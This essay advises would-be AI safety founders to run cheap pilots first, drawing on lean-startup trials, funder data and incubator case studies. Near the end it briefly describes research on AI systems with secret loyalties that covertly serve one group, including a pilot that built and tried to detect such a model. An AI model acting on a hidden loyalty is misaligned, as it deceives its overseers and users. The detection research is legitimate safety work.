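# Piloting cheaply before founding an AI safety organization

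## What a pilot is and why new AI safety projects are told to start with one

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Small nonprofits do much of this work, including research groups, training programmes, policy institutes and teams that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Someone founding a new one can launch it at the size they think it needs, with staff, a budget for several years and a public name. Or they can first run a pilot, a small version that lasts a few weeks or months, and then decide whether to build the full one. Funders and experienced founders often recommend starting with a pilot.

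That small version is a pilot, a time-limited project run to learn whether a larger one is worth building. Suppose a founder wants to start a school for AI safety engineers. The pilot could be a single six-week evening course for a dozen people, held in a borrowed room and using teaching materials that other programmes have published. If half the class stops coming by the third week, the founder learns this before hiring anyone. The end date matters as much as the size, because a pilot without one can become a permanent organization without anyone deciding that it should.

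A minimum viable product (MVP) is narrower. It is the simplest version of a product or service that can test its most doubtful assumption with real users. For a tool that checks AI models for deceptive behaviour, that assumption may be that someone at an AI company would read the results. The MVP could then be a report on one model, which the founder writes by hand and sends to five safety engineers. *The Promise of Lean Experimentation* (Ma and Murray, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2015) describes a still cheaper kind, the "paper MVP", which is a flyer or sign-up page for a service that does not exist yet.

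A pilot should be based on a theory of change, a written chain of steps from what the project does to the result its founders want. For a policy fellowship, the steps might be: the fellowship trains engineers in how law is made, legislators hire them, they improve the bills they work on, AI companies become more careful, and the risk of a catastrophe falls. A pilot with eight fellows can test the first step and perhaps the second, but it gives almost no information about the last.

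A seed grant, the first money a new project receives before it has a track record, can fund a pilot. For example, a donor might pay three researchers for a year to find out whether their research agenda is worth pursuing. If the researchers have no legal entity, they can start before incorporating by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that holds a project's money and handles its administration. People who lack a settled idea or a full team might apply to an incubator, a programme that helps them choose an idea, find co-founders and launch. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, lists several incubators that cater to AI safety, including Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab.

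### From lean startups to AI safety

The advice to start small comes from business. Toyota developed "lean" manufacturing to cut waste in production. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs later borrowed the word for a way of launching companies, which Eric Ries set out in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*. The reasoning is that a new company's plan is mostly guesses about what customers want, so its founders should build as little as they can, put it in front of customers, measure what happens and revise the plan. According to Ma and Murray, lean production makes a good idea efficient, while the lean startup is for finding out whether the idea is worth pursuing.

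Nonprofits began to copy this. In March 2010 Worldreader, which brings digital books to poor children, gave Kindles to 16 sixth-graders in Ayenyah, Ghana, before building anything larger. The screens kept breaking because the children sat on the devices during recess. Staff taught the pupils to look after them and took the broken screens back to the manufacturer, which made the next models tougher. CHIRLA, an immigrant-rights group in Los Angeles, wrote flyers for 14 services it might offer and asked more than 100 people about them. Ten had too little demand or needed a lot of rework. According to Ma and Murray, this took a few months.

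Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator, brought a version of the method to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and that helped popularize AI safety. Since 2018 the incubator has been the flagship programme of an organization now named Ambitious Impact. Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) explains that the incubator's staff first research which interventions do the most good per dollar, then recruit founders to carry them out, the reverse of the usual order. Joey Savoie recalls in *New EA book* (2022) that the programme's handbook began as a list of blog posts for participants, and Charity Entrepreneurship's *Become a charity entrepreneur* advertises the handbook as combining lean-startup know-how with altruistic thinking.

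Charity Entrepreneurship's handbook, *How to Launch a High Impact Nonprofit* (2021), is much more pessimistic than the business literature about what a pilot proves. Its chapter on disadvantages opens with two founders, John and Alice, who choose their idea carefully, run a promising pilot and execute well for three years, only for a randomized controlled trial to find that their programme has no significant effect. The staff estimate that even one of the best charities has an over 50% chance of ending up with little or no impact. They don't explain how they reached this figure, but they quote David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who estimated that perhaps three quarters or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes produce small effects or none. If that is roughly right, most new projects will disappoint, and a cheap way to find out early is worth having. The incubator's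 general advice, in *I Have a Charity Idea. Any Advice?*, is similarly to compare at least ten ideas and try to destroy your own.

An AI safety nonprofit, though, gets weaker feedback from its users than a software company does. A company's customers pay for the product, use it, and are the people it is for, so when they stop paying, the founders know it isn't serving them. In a charity, the donor pays and somebody else uses the service. Worldreader's users were at least the children it wanted to help, so watching them read came close to watching the result. AI safety projects usually lack even that link. They hope to protect more or less everyone, not just the people who take a course on AI risk or read an evaluation report, so students may love a course that has no effect on how anyone builds AI.

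Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest AI safety funder in this story. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders warns that nonprofits have no rising revenue to show that something works, and that even a for-profit safety company's revenue may not track its impact. The outcome that matters, a catastrophe not happening, is nearly impossible to measure. John and Alice had a later trial to correct their pilot, but no one can run a randomized trial of whether a policy fellowship prevents an AI disaster.

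Ma and Murray concede much of this for the social sector, writing that small experiments suit discrete programmes but cannot settle fundamental questions about a theory of change. For AI safety, this seems to mean that a pilot can rule out an idea, by showing that nobody turns up or that the team cannot do the work, but is much less able to confirm one.

### What founding commits people to

The commitment involved in founding an organization is as much a reason to pilot first as what the pilot teaches. Charity Entrepreneurship tells its readers that most of the work in a young nonprofit is operational, such as revising budgets, talking to lawyers and drafting employment contracts. This often surprises researchers who expect to keep doing research. The handbook has chapters on legal compliance, finances and managing a team, and it suggests that founders save six to twelve months of living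 costs before they begin. Coefficient Giving tells people to look for another way to contribute if they are not ready to give considerable time over the coming years.

Much of this is hard to undo. Employees have left other jobs, and some have moved cities. An incorporated charity has to file accounts and usually answers to a board, and closing it properly takes legal work. Donors gave money for a particular plan and expect it to be carried out, so it is awkward to tell them five months in that the idea was wrong. The organization's name is also public, and other people may already be avoiding the topic because someone seems to be working on it.

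A volunteer project is easier to stop than an organization. In *Writing about my job*, the co-founder of Hive, an animal advocacy charity, describes how a newsletter that began as volunteer work brought in a year of feedback before it became a full-time job. If readers hadn't cared, the co-founder could have stopped the newsletter without dismissing staff or disappointing donors.

### The 2023 case for more organizations

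The best-known argument for founding more AI safety organizations already included a pilot. Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, an AI safety research organization, when he published *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He began by granting that starting a new organization is probably unreasonable in normal circumstances, and that it is wiser to join an existing one, get mentorship and help it grow. But he thought circumstances were not normal, because many more capable people wanted to work on AI safety than existing organizations could hire.

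He put the gap at 2 to 20 times the number of available places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one included people who would need up to six months and decent mentorship. He also argued that the field, which then had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time workers, would have to grow roughly a thousandfold if making AI safe was about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo programme (400,000). Existing organizations might grow tenfold every four years, but Hobbhahn expected powerful AI by 2033 or sooner, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought this would probably require new organizations.

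Hobbhahn argued that little would be lost if most of these projects failed, since many of the people involved would otherwise have had no place in the field and could take their new skills to other safety organizations. He suggested that two to five people first work together for half a year on independent funding, then either make the arrangement permanent or disband with "no hard feelings". He proposed funding such attempts with a standard "starter package", one version of which would provide $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, for groups of up to five.

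Hobbhahn called the piece biased because he had just founded an organization himself. He also said he had no solid method for the talent estimate, which he based on watching his own and other groups' hiring. The comparison with the Apollo programme is even looser, with little to support it except that both are large technical efforts.

Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, replied under the essay that the funder wanted to spend more on the field but had too few staff to assess every plausible proposal. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to study or change careers. She wrote that seeding new organizations often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. So in 2023, a group that wanted to follow Hobbhahn's advice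 could not count on getting funding quickly, even for a small project.

### Money and founders in late 2026

Funding has since grown a great deal. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2024. Coefficient Giving still turns down many proposals, including good ones, but Oehlsen says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that her own staff's time is the main limit on doing more.

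Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project working on them, mainly because nobody promising applies to run one. His examples include better ways to report AI incidents and technology for verifying international AI treaties. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, with scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Its smallest grants are for developing and testing an idea, so a pilot is now a standard stage in the largest funder's process, although a team with a strong enough reputation can skip it.

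Some observers doubt funders' account of the shortage. The writer Scott Alexander, replying to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, said he could name five organizations able to put another $10 million to good use and asked why they were not fully funded. He was told partly that some did not meet the standard for additional funding, and partly that nobody had time to look at them. The new money is also unevenly spread across kinds of project. Vael Gates, who used to work in grassroots advocacy, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that groups organizing the public have remained very underfunded compared with the rest of the field.

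There is also no general shortage of would-be founders. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (2026) reports that a two-week programme for prospective co-founders in San Francisco filled 30 places within days of being announced and turned away strong applicants. Kidd reported that fellowship applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. Hobbhahn's claim that founders lose little if a project fails therefore still looks sound for a recent graduate whom every organization has rejected. It looks weaker for experienced researchers whom any organization would hire, and they are the people Coefficient Giving most wants to see start something.

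Larger sums may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Those gifts may go to global health or animal welfare as easily as to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said he had "basically no idea" what to expect because each donor will decide individually (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

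Prices could also fall first. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, observed that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, informally asked a handful of people close to the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the field's older donors also hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash would reduce what both older and newer donors can give.

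Oehlsen argues that organizations need calendar time to hire and grow, and that AI capable of transforming society may be only a few years off, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. On that view, a year-long pilot uses up valuable time. But a founder who hires ten employees this winter, expecting donations in the spring, is relying on money that depends on a share price. A three-month pilot funded by a grant already in the bank avoids that risk.

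## How to design a cheap pilot and read its result

Designing a pilot starts with a one-page theory of change. For example, a founder might plan a service that sends state legislators' staff a reliable briefing on any AI bill within 48 hours. The founder's theory depends on four steps, any of which could fail: staff ask for briefings, the team writes good ones on time, legislators improve their bills because of them, and AI companies take more care as a result.

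The founder then considers which assumptions a small pilot can test and picks the one most likely to sink the project. The last step in the example, from better bills to more careful companies, is probably the most doubtful, but six weeks of work won't settle it. The first step is doubtful too, because legislators' staff already get free briefings from lobbyists and may see no reason to trust a stranger's. It is also easy to check, and if it is false, the rest of the page doesn't matter.

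The next step is to interview intended users. Almost any legislative aide will agree that fast briefings sound useful, because agreeing takes no effort. A founder learns more by asking for a small commitment, such as naming the next bill the aide has to cover and setting aside twenty minutes on Thursday to go through a draft. A company can ask for money. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Lukas Petersson passes on advice from Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed his company Andon Labs, to charge more than feels comfortable. Customers who want the product will haggle before they walk away. Petersson also warns that AI safety products often have few potential customers, mostly researchers and government staff. If a product has only forty possible users in the world, a founder who approaches thirty of them clumsily has few left to try.

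The test should be the smallest one that could prove the assumption wrong. Here the founder might write briefings by hand for eight offices over six weeks, with no website or brand. Counting guests at a launch reception would be easier, but even a good turnout wouldn't show that anyone reads the briefings, because people attend receptions for many reasons.

During the pilot, the founders should do the work themselves. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Five Lessons Learned by Our Charity Entrepreneurs*, written after the incubator launched six charities in 2019, advises against recruiting anyone this early because plans change too quickly. A charity that hires a team lead in India may find a week later that Vietnam was the better country. The incubator also recommends running one pilot at a time, since two co-founders have enough trouble managing one well. When founders do start hiring, it suggests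 trying people out as contractors first. The advice against early hiring fits an AI safety research group less well, because the pilot may mainly need to show whether these particular people work well together. They can test this as prospective co-founders on short grants, as Hobbhahn proposed, without anyone becoming an employee.

Before sending the first briefing, the founder writes down what result would count as a pass, because six weeks later they will be fond of the project and able to explain away almost any result. If only two offices came back, for example, the founder could argue that those were the influential ones. A reasonable threshold might be that at least four of the eight offices ask for a second briefing without a reminder.

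Whether eight offices are enough depends on how far apart success and failure are. Suppose a service worth building would win back 60% of offices and a useless one 20%. If the offices decide independently, the good service has about an 83% chance of reaching the mark of four, and the useless one about 6%. Lowering the mark to three raises those chances to about 95% and 20%. But if the weaker service would win back 40% of offices, it still has about a 41% chance of reaching four, and the founder needs more offices or a test that better separates the two.

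The result leads to one of three decisions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice with a threshold, the lowest chance of success at which an idea deserves full commitment. Founders continue if their current idea's chance of success meets the threshold. If it falls short, they switch to their next idea if they expect that one to meet the threshold, and stop otherwise.

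### Randomized trials of the method

Researchers have tested something close to this routine on business founders. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 116 Italian start-ups received ten training sessions on getting market feedback. About half, chosen at random, also learned to work like scientists, by predicting how their idea would perform and rigorously testing those predictions. The others assessed their ideas however they liked. According to the trial's entry in Innovation Growth Lab's database, 49% of the science-trained founders switched to a different idea at least once, against 21% of the others. Slightly more of the science-trained founders gave up within nine months (40% against 35%), but that difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

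The 2024 paper added three more trials, in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. Both groups learned about interviews, surveys and experiments, and each instructor taught both kinds of class. The science-trained founders also had to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive hypotheses from it and design tests for them. One London participant, who sold consumer electronics, believed customers care about solving a problem and not about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and left the rest listed as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

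In the combined sample, 34% of firms quit. The training raised the chance of quitting by 9.8 percentage points and brought quitting forward by about 2.7 weeks. It also raised the chance of making exactly one radical change of course by 8.3 points and lowered the chance of making more than two by 3.7 points. Gambardella (2018), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, a talk on the early results, gave a reason to expect more quitting. About 84% of American start-ups fail within seven years, so founders who predict better will mostly predict failure.

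Trained firms also earned €6,999 more on average over the months observed, but this result is less reliable because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial showed a clear revenue effect by itself. In *Making business model decisions like scientists*, Novelli and Spina (2024) found that, among 261 entrepreneurs, the effect on performance depended on how developed the business already was. In slides on the UK trial, Novelli (2022) reported revenue growth for the more developed firms. Leaderonomics' *Rapid or Right* (2025), an article about this research, warns that the scientific approach can hurt some start-ups' short-term results. A project at the pilot stage is barely developed, so its founders shouldn't count on the revenue gain.

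The findings on quitting and changing course seem the most likely to carry over to nonprofits, because founders of any organization make those decisions. But the trials compared two ways of testing, and everyone in them learned to gather evidence, so they don't show what a pilot adds over no pilot. They also can't show that the founders who quit were right to, since nobody saw how the abandoned businesses would have done. The same core team ran all four trials, and FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, an index of repeated studies, lists no replication of the combined study. I consider the trials moderate evidence that writing down a theory and testing it makes people drop projects sooner, and almost no evidence about impact in a charity.

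### What a pilot is worth

A founder can calculate whether a pilot is worth its cost after guessing a few numbers. In an invented example, launching the full project costs $400,000, success is worth $1,000,000, and the chance of success is 30%. Launching immediately, without a pilot, has an expected value of 0.3 × $1,000,000 − $400,000 = −$100,000, so a founder with no further information should drop the idea.

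The founder could first run a pilot that costs 25. Projects that would succeed pass it 80% of the time, and projects that would fail pass it 20% of the time. The chance of a pass is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. Projects that would succeed account for 24 of those 38 percentage points, so a pass raises the chance of success from 30% to about 63%. If the founder launches only after a pass, the expected benefit is 0.24 × 1,000 = 240 and the expected launch cost is 0.38 × 400 = 152. The expected gain is 88, or 63 after paying for the pilot.

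| Plan | Chance of a pass | Chance of success after a pass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | no pilot | 30% without a test | −100 |
| Pilot that 80% of good and 20% of bad projects pass | 38% | 63% | +63 |
| Pilot that 60% of good and 40% of bad projects pass | 46% | 39% | −25 |
| The 80%/20% pilot, if delay cuts the value of success by 10% | 38% | 63% | +39 |

With the same costs and the 80%/20% pilot, testing first is the best choice only if the starting chance of success is between about 19% and 67%. Below that range, the founder should drop the idea without paying for a test, and above it, the founder should launch without one. The researchers who ran the first Italian trial similarly argued in VoxEU that the scientific approach makes the most difference for ideas that are neither very good nor very bad, which they think describes most business ideas.

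### When reality gives little feedback

The table's third row is worrying for AI safety. If good projects pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a pass raises the chance of success only to 39%. Launching needs at least a 40% chance to break even, so the founder shouldn't launch whatever the pilot shows, and the 25 spent on it is wasted. Two passes in a row would raise the chance to about 49%, enough to justify a launch, but the plan as a whole still loses about 17 after paying for the second test.

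Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, raised a similar objection in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wrote that founders constantly have to make hard judgements without mentors to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding, and struggled to think of successful organizations that lacked a highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that people learn founding best by doing it, and that a healthy ecosystem has many start-ups even if most are doomed.

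How much Nanda's objection counts against piloting depends on why projects fail. A short pilot can measure demand (whether users come back), delivery (whether the team produces good work on time) and team fit (whether the founders still want to work together). It can't measure whether the work lowers the risk from AI. Imagine 100 projects, of which 30 would succeed. Suppose 50 of the 70 failures come from poor demand or delivery and 20 from a mistaken theory of change. A pilot that passes 80% of the projects with adequate demand and delivery, and 10% of the rest, lets through 30% of the failures and is worth +35 at the earlier prices. If instead 50 failures come from a mistaken theory and 20 from poor demand or delivery, the same pilot lets through 60% of the failures. A pass then raises the chance of success only from 30% to 36%, and the pilot is useless.

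Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, but Nanda's comments suggest the second, at least for research organizations. He thinks most attempts to found one in his own specialty are doomed. Founders there would learn more from asking experienced researchers to criticize their theory of change than from another month of testing demand. Demand can even mislead them, because AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and local prestige, as another commenter on the same essay pointed out. An AI company may like a pilot that does little for safety.

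Sign-ups for a quick pilot can depend on how people are invited. The December 2026 co-founding sprint in San Francisco filled its 30 places within days, but only after a weak start. According to keesbrinkmans, the organizers heard that they had funding and decided to launch a programme on another continent a week later, before they had designed it. Announcing it everywhere they could brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam, and keesbrinkmans was scared to book the flight. They then emailed selected people directly, which filled the places and brought in the most capable participants. Muthu's *Hacking away at p(doom)* describes a similar experience at an AI safety hackathon for about 30 people, where a burst of cold LinkedIn messages filled the room.

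If the organizers had set a pass mark of twenty sign-ups from public posts, they would have stopped after two days and wrongly concluded that there was no demand. A founder should therefore decide in advance which failures call for a different channel and which call for stopping. Filling the programme tested only recruitment. It was due to open on 3 December, so there has been no time to see whether participants found co-founders, let alone whether their organizations do any good. A useful next measure would be how many pairs are still working together after six months, and how many of them would have met anyway.

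### What waiting costs

Another objection is that slow, lean growth suits only people with years to spare. An AI safety founder who expects transformative AI within three or four years can't spend seven years changing a product until it sells, as a software company can. Oehlsen argues for funding organizations sooner because of a similar worry.

The table's last row shows the effect of delay. If the pilot delays the launch enough to cut the value of success by 10%, the plan is worth 39 instead of 63, but launching at once is still worth −100. The delay would have to cut that value by about 26% before the pilot stopped being worthwhile. Even then, the right choice would be to drop the project, because urgency doesn't improve its 30% chance of success.

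The objection is stronger for projects that already look good. The 10% loss from waiting narrows the range of success chances for which testing first is best, from 19–67% to about 22–57%. An experienced team with a 60% chance of success should therefore pilot if waiting loses nothing, but launch immediately if it causes the 10% loss. However, founders estimate their own chances, and most of them probably put themselves in this group.

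Founders in a hurry can also shorten the pilot. A 10% loss over three months means the value of success is falling by about a third each year, a steep decline even for someone who expects transformative AI soon. At that rate, a three-week pilot would lose only about 2% of the value, and if it were as accurate as the longer one, the plan would be worth about 57. Petersson, who also thinks AI could transform society within a few years, abandoned his company's first idea and had revenue from a new one three weeks later.

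## Who pays for testing an idea, and what their record shows

Founders still have to pay rent during a three-week pilot. People with little more than an idea can apply to the new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, which makes charitable grants, or to *Incubator Week*, run by BlueDot, which is best known for its AI safety courses. They can also apply to the Generator Residency, announced in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, or for the post advertised in GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026). Catalyze Impact, an incubator, and Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, are for people ready to set up an organization. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, wants teams that have already tested their plan.

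| Support | Length | Money | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | varies | usually under $150,000 | a new project |
| Incubator Week | 5 days | expenses, then up to $200,000 | usually a possible co-founder |
| Generator Residency | 3 months | $6,000 a month, housing and a project budget | a talent for running projects |
| Entrepreneur-in-Residence | 12 months | a salary and about $150,000 | an interest in founding something in AI governance or safety |
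| Catalyze's first cohort | about 3 months | a stipend on request and access to donors | a plan, or willingness to join someone else's |
| Project Tailwind's smallest grants | 9–18 months | $200,000 to $2 million | a proposal and relevant skills |
| Founders Residency | 6 months | none | a tested plan |

### Paying people to explore

The Transformative AI Fund replaces EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging about $43,000. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. Most people would have to spend months on uncertain fundraising to found an organization when they could take a safe job, so more of them try when early funding is reliable. Many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds doesn't say how many pilots never ran for lack of $25,000, but that amount can support a tiny team for months.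 When Catalyze was starting out, its founders told donors that $5,000 would keep them going for a month.

Other funders also give small sums. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 234 grants in 2025 from Manifund, an online funding platform, an average of about $26,000 each. According to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, BlueDot offers up to $10,000 to people who can name the specific cost holding them up, and decides in around five working days.

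EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing, and a few big successes to make up for the rest. A failed pilot is therefore a normal expense for the fund, which is starting with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000. But a founder who needs a second grant has a reason to describe a weak result as promising. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and these would be a good place to count the projects that stopped.

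BlueDot's first incubator, in autumn 2025, was a rough pilot. BlueDot had invited seven people to London for an in-person course, and only decided on the first day to run something closer to an incubator. The staff hoped to find at least one pair of co-founders, but saw almost immediately that no two participants would start anything together. They blamed how they had selected participants, and BlueDot now asks people to apply with a friend or colleague. Still, according to BlueDot's *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, one project from the week, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models, received £50,000 and was hiring a month later. If the staff had stuck strictly to their original target, they would have ended the programme after one try.

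Incubator Week now takes place in San Francisco, and participants don't have to leave their jobs to attend. Pairs who work well together can pitch for a grant, while those who don't have lost only a week. BlueDot reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That averages more than $200,000 each, but one or two large investments could account for most of it. BlueDot doesn't report the number of organizations, or how many pairs decided against founding one.

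Constellation and Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, designed the Generator Residency for organizers and managers, whom they consider harder to find than researchers. Residents spend the first few weeks pitching projects and then carry one out. The first 27 residents arrived in Berkeley in summer 2026. One interviewed more than ten managers at AI safety organizations about their difficulties, wrote a curriculum based on the answers and began piloting workshops. Another worked as chief of staff to someone starting a new organization, which let the resident observe the founding process without being the founder.

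After the residency, a project can become an organization or move into an existing one, and residents who drop their projects get help finding a job. The organizers aim to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within a year. Nobody can check the result until August 2027, and the placement rate will be weak evidence of whether the projects were any good.

GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, says most clearly that stopping is acceptable. Its advertisement lists "a deliberate decision not to launch" as one way for the year to end. This is easier to believe because GovAI pays its entrepreneur for the whole year whatever they conclude, while a founder living on a six-month grant needs good news by month five. It can be an expensive way to learn that an idea is bad. The salary in Washington is typically $80,000 to $180,000, so with the seed money a year could cost as much as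 $330,000, though someone who stops early needn't spend it all. GovAI published the advertisement in July 2026, so it is too early for results. The two organizations it cites as successes, Trajectory Labs and the Safe AI Forum, came from alumni of its earlier programmes.

### Catalyze Impact's first cohort

Catalyze Impact's first incubator was also a pilot. The team originally planned to support independent researchers, but then decided that the field had too few organizations and announced a trial of an incubator like Charity Entrepreneurship's. The full version would run for three months, two of them in London, with up to 20 people. It would cost $635,000, and the team had received $30,000.

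Catalyze asked for $15,000 to $60,000 to keep going while it tried cheaper versions of its incubator. It planned to coach new research groups, help people look for co-founders online and, with enough money, run a short in-person programme for a few founders. Ryan Kidd of MATS, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave enough to fund about three months. He recommended running a minimal incubator first to find out how good the founders and projects were and whether funders wanted them. He wasn't sure the field had enough senior researchers to lead many new organizations.

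Over the following months the team ran a one-week design sprint with a group that evaluates AI models, advised other founders, and held a dinner for about 25 people and a Q&A session for about 40. Around 130 people expressed interest in the incubator, which was decent evidence of demand from would-be founders.

By spring 2024 Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, half the minimum it had set for even a reduced programme. It went ahead with one month in London instead of two. Participants first spent November and December working on joint projects online. Each pair then decided whether to continue, and the staff decided whether to accept them. A bad match could therefore end before anyone had travelled to London or registered a company.

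More than 200 people applied, and the programme ended with 11 organizations. Their work varies a good deal, according to Catalyze Impact's list. Luthien builds tools for controlling AI systems that may act against their users, More Light protects people who speak up inside AI companies, and TamperSec makes boxes that detect tampering with AI hardware. Some of the organizations already existed, so the incubator may have helped them but didn't create them. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, with three other backers, and Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice, was already planning its third animal research facility.

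Catalyze set its targets for success in advance. Three in five participants should still be working with a co-founder from the programme four months after it ended, and 30% of the organizations should have raised over $1 million within a year. When Catalyze announced the 11 organizations, seven listed a single founder. Two of those seven founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, later teamed up as Coordinal Research, so at least one match took longer than the programme. In 2025, Catalyze gave funding figures for three organizations. Luthien had nearly $190,000, Coordinal had $110,000, and Wiser Human, which tests safeguards on AI systems, had $15,000 of the $400,000 it wanted. These were early figures, but all were far below $1 million.

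All three sums came through Catalyze Impact's seed network, for which it recruited donors who could give at least $15,000 a year. Catalyze planned to show them three to six proposals in each round, and they could choose for themselves or defer to experts. It thought $50,000 to $300,000 was enough to launch an organization. The network probably saves founders months of introductions. But these donors met the projects through the incubator, so their gifts are weaker evidence of quality than money from a funder with no connection to it.

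Most of the other results are participants' opinions. On average, they estimated that the programme sped up their founding by about 11 months, which required them to guess how long they would have taken alone. After the online phase, 66% said their time was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after London. Part of that rise may come from the selection halfway through, if people who dropped out didn't answer the second survey. Some of the testimony is more specific. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human valued the candid weekly feedback from mentors. Jai Dhyani of Luthien arrived with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit, and had more than a year of funding within three months of finishing.

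In September 2025, Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* reported that the organizations were at work and that Catalyze would run several programmes a year from 2026. These accounts don't show how many of the 11 still operate in late 2026. Coordinal had apparently already merged two of them. Another, Cecilia Callas's AI Leadership Collective, had planned a fellowship for 25 employees of AI companies, but by then Callas was describing a communications project.

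### Larger grants and tested plans

The smallest Tailwind grant, $200,000, is more than Catalyze had raised for a whole cohort by spring 2024. Coefficient Giving doesn't require recipients to have a legal entity. If one idea is going well after three months, they can apply for the next tier, of $2 million to $20 million. Coefficient Giving also urges founders to talk first to anyone already working on the problem, and it will consider funding a new team at an existing organization instead. Founders can therefore give up the new organization if another organization is a better place for the project, but the guidance offers less to those who conclude that nobody should do the project.

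A pilot of this size, with several people on competitive salaries, requires some of the commitments that a pilot is supposed to postpone. Some founders skip the pilot. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, but that is much weaker evidence that he can run an institute than that he is an excellent mathematician. Tailwind is too new to have a record.

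Constellation's Founders Residency turns away people who are still exploring. It gives three to six teams desks, an adviser and introductions to funders, and expects most of them to arrive with money. It considers a plan tested if the founders have gone over it with people who know the area, often in an earlier programme. It doesn't require that users have tried anything. The staff review each team's progress around the fourth month, but they expect most teams to go on building in their own offices. The next cohort starts in January 2027.

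### Two years of Formation Research

Alfie Lamerton became a founder after ticking a box on a form at the end of a BlueDot course in 2024. The form asked whether participants wanted to start an organization, and Adam Jones, who led the course, invited Lamerton to develop one together. BlueDot gave £4,000 and hosted Lamerton for eight weeks at a shared London office for AI safety groups. Lamerton used the time to decide what the organization should do and to apply for longer-term funding.

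Lock-in occurs when harmful features of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, become stable for a very long time. Formation Research's *Minimising Lock-In Risk* set ambitious goals for the first year. Lamerton would estimate the probability of lock-in, publish a paper and a set of tests for language models, and get the British government to name lock-in as a key risk. Lamerton would work alone, or with one more researcher in the second half of the year if enough money came in.

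Solid progress took about nine months of full-time work. The Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025) records a grant of $80,300 that July. Lamerton tested technical ideas in projects lasting from a day to several months. Meanwhile, Lamerton writes in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, Forethought, a research group founded at about the same time, was doing the conceptual work "much better and faster than me".

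Forethought had also published a paper on how AI could help someone stage a coup. One of its scenarios was secret loyalty, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group. Lamerton designed a six-week pilot to build a small example of such a system and try to detect the loyalty. Forethought's researchers happened to be looking for someone to do technical work on this and introduced Lamerton to Fabien Roger, who helped continue the project after the six weeks. A few months later they had the first working examples.

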